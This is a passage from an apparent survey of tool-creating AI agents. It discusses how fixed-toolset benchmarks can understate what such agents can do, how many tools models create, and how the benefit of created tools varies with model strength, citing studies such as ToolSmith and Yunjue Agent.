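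This experiment concerns given tools, because the agents' developers supplied the code interpreter and neither agent keeps a library of functions. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about created tools. If running code hardly changes which problems an agent can solve, saving that code is unlikely to change it much either. The result may not apply to other tasks, because a model can often answer this experiment's questions just by looking at the picture, but it couldn't count the customers in a 400,000-row file without running code. The method is easier to apply elsewhere. Researchers can take each task that an agent solved with a created tool and check whether the same agent can solve it without one.

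### Judging an agent that can write tools

A test with a fixed toolset can understate what an agent could do if its users let it write tools. The size of the gap depends on the toolset. A test that allows no code can miss whole classes of tasks, such as those like the spreadsheet map in DynaSaur's evaluation. A test that includes a code interpreter already measures most of what the agent can do and mainly leaves out the benefit of a library of saved tools.

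A short test can miss that benefit too. Yunjue Agent needed about 1,000 questions before its ratio of new tools to calls became low. A benchmark that deletes the agent's files after each task would never show an effect like this, but the same agent might handle similar tasks at one company every day for months.

Allowing an agent to write tools doesn't always raise its score. ToolSmith's agents did worse with tools from a weak model, and in *SkillEvolBench* most models did worse on new tasks with skills they had revised after failures. An evaluator who wants to know the most an agent can do would therefore have to test it both with and without tool creation. Adding a version that can run code but must discard it would also show whether keeping tools lets the agent solve more tasks or just saves it work, provided that every version has the same budget.

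A stronger model may need fewer created tools, because it can do more on its own. GPT-5.4, for example, did well on WebSight even though none of its ready-made tools was meant for that benchmark. SMITH's tools made much more difference to a very small model than to a larger one that could write its own. ToolSmith also produced fewer tools from the failures of stronger models: 264 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 218 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 173 for GPT-5. On the related benchmarks, the gain from created tools shrank from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.0 for GPT-5.

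On ToolSmith's ten other benchmarks, however, the two stronger models gained more than the smallest one. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smallest model is worse at choosing from a longer list of tools. *Live-SWE-agent* also reports that tool creation works better with stronger models.

The number of tools a model creates depends on its tendencies as well as its ability. On DeepSearchQA, Yunjue Agent created 75 tools with GPT-5 and 47 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. With Gemini 3 Pro it created only 16 or 34 (the paper gives both figures) but scored slightly higher than with GPT-5. Li and colleagues write that Gemini is more confident in its own knowledge and more prone to making things up, while GPT-5 tends to check its results with more tools.

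A stronger model is less likely to fail because it lacks a tool, but it is also better at writing and using new ones. The reduced need probably matters more on tasks the model can nearly solve already, and the greater skill on harder tasks that require a tool it doesn't have. As models improve, created tools will therefore tend to look less useful on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, even if agents are using them to do harder work elsewhere.
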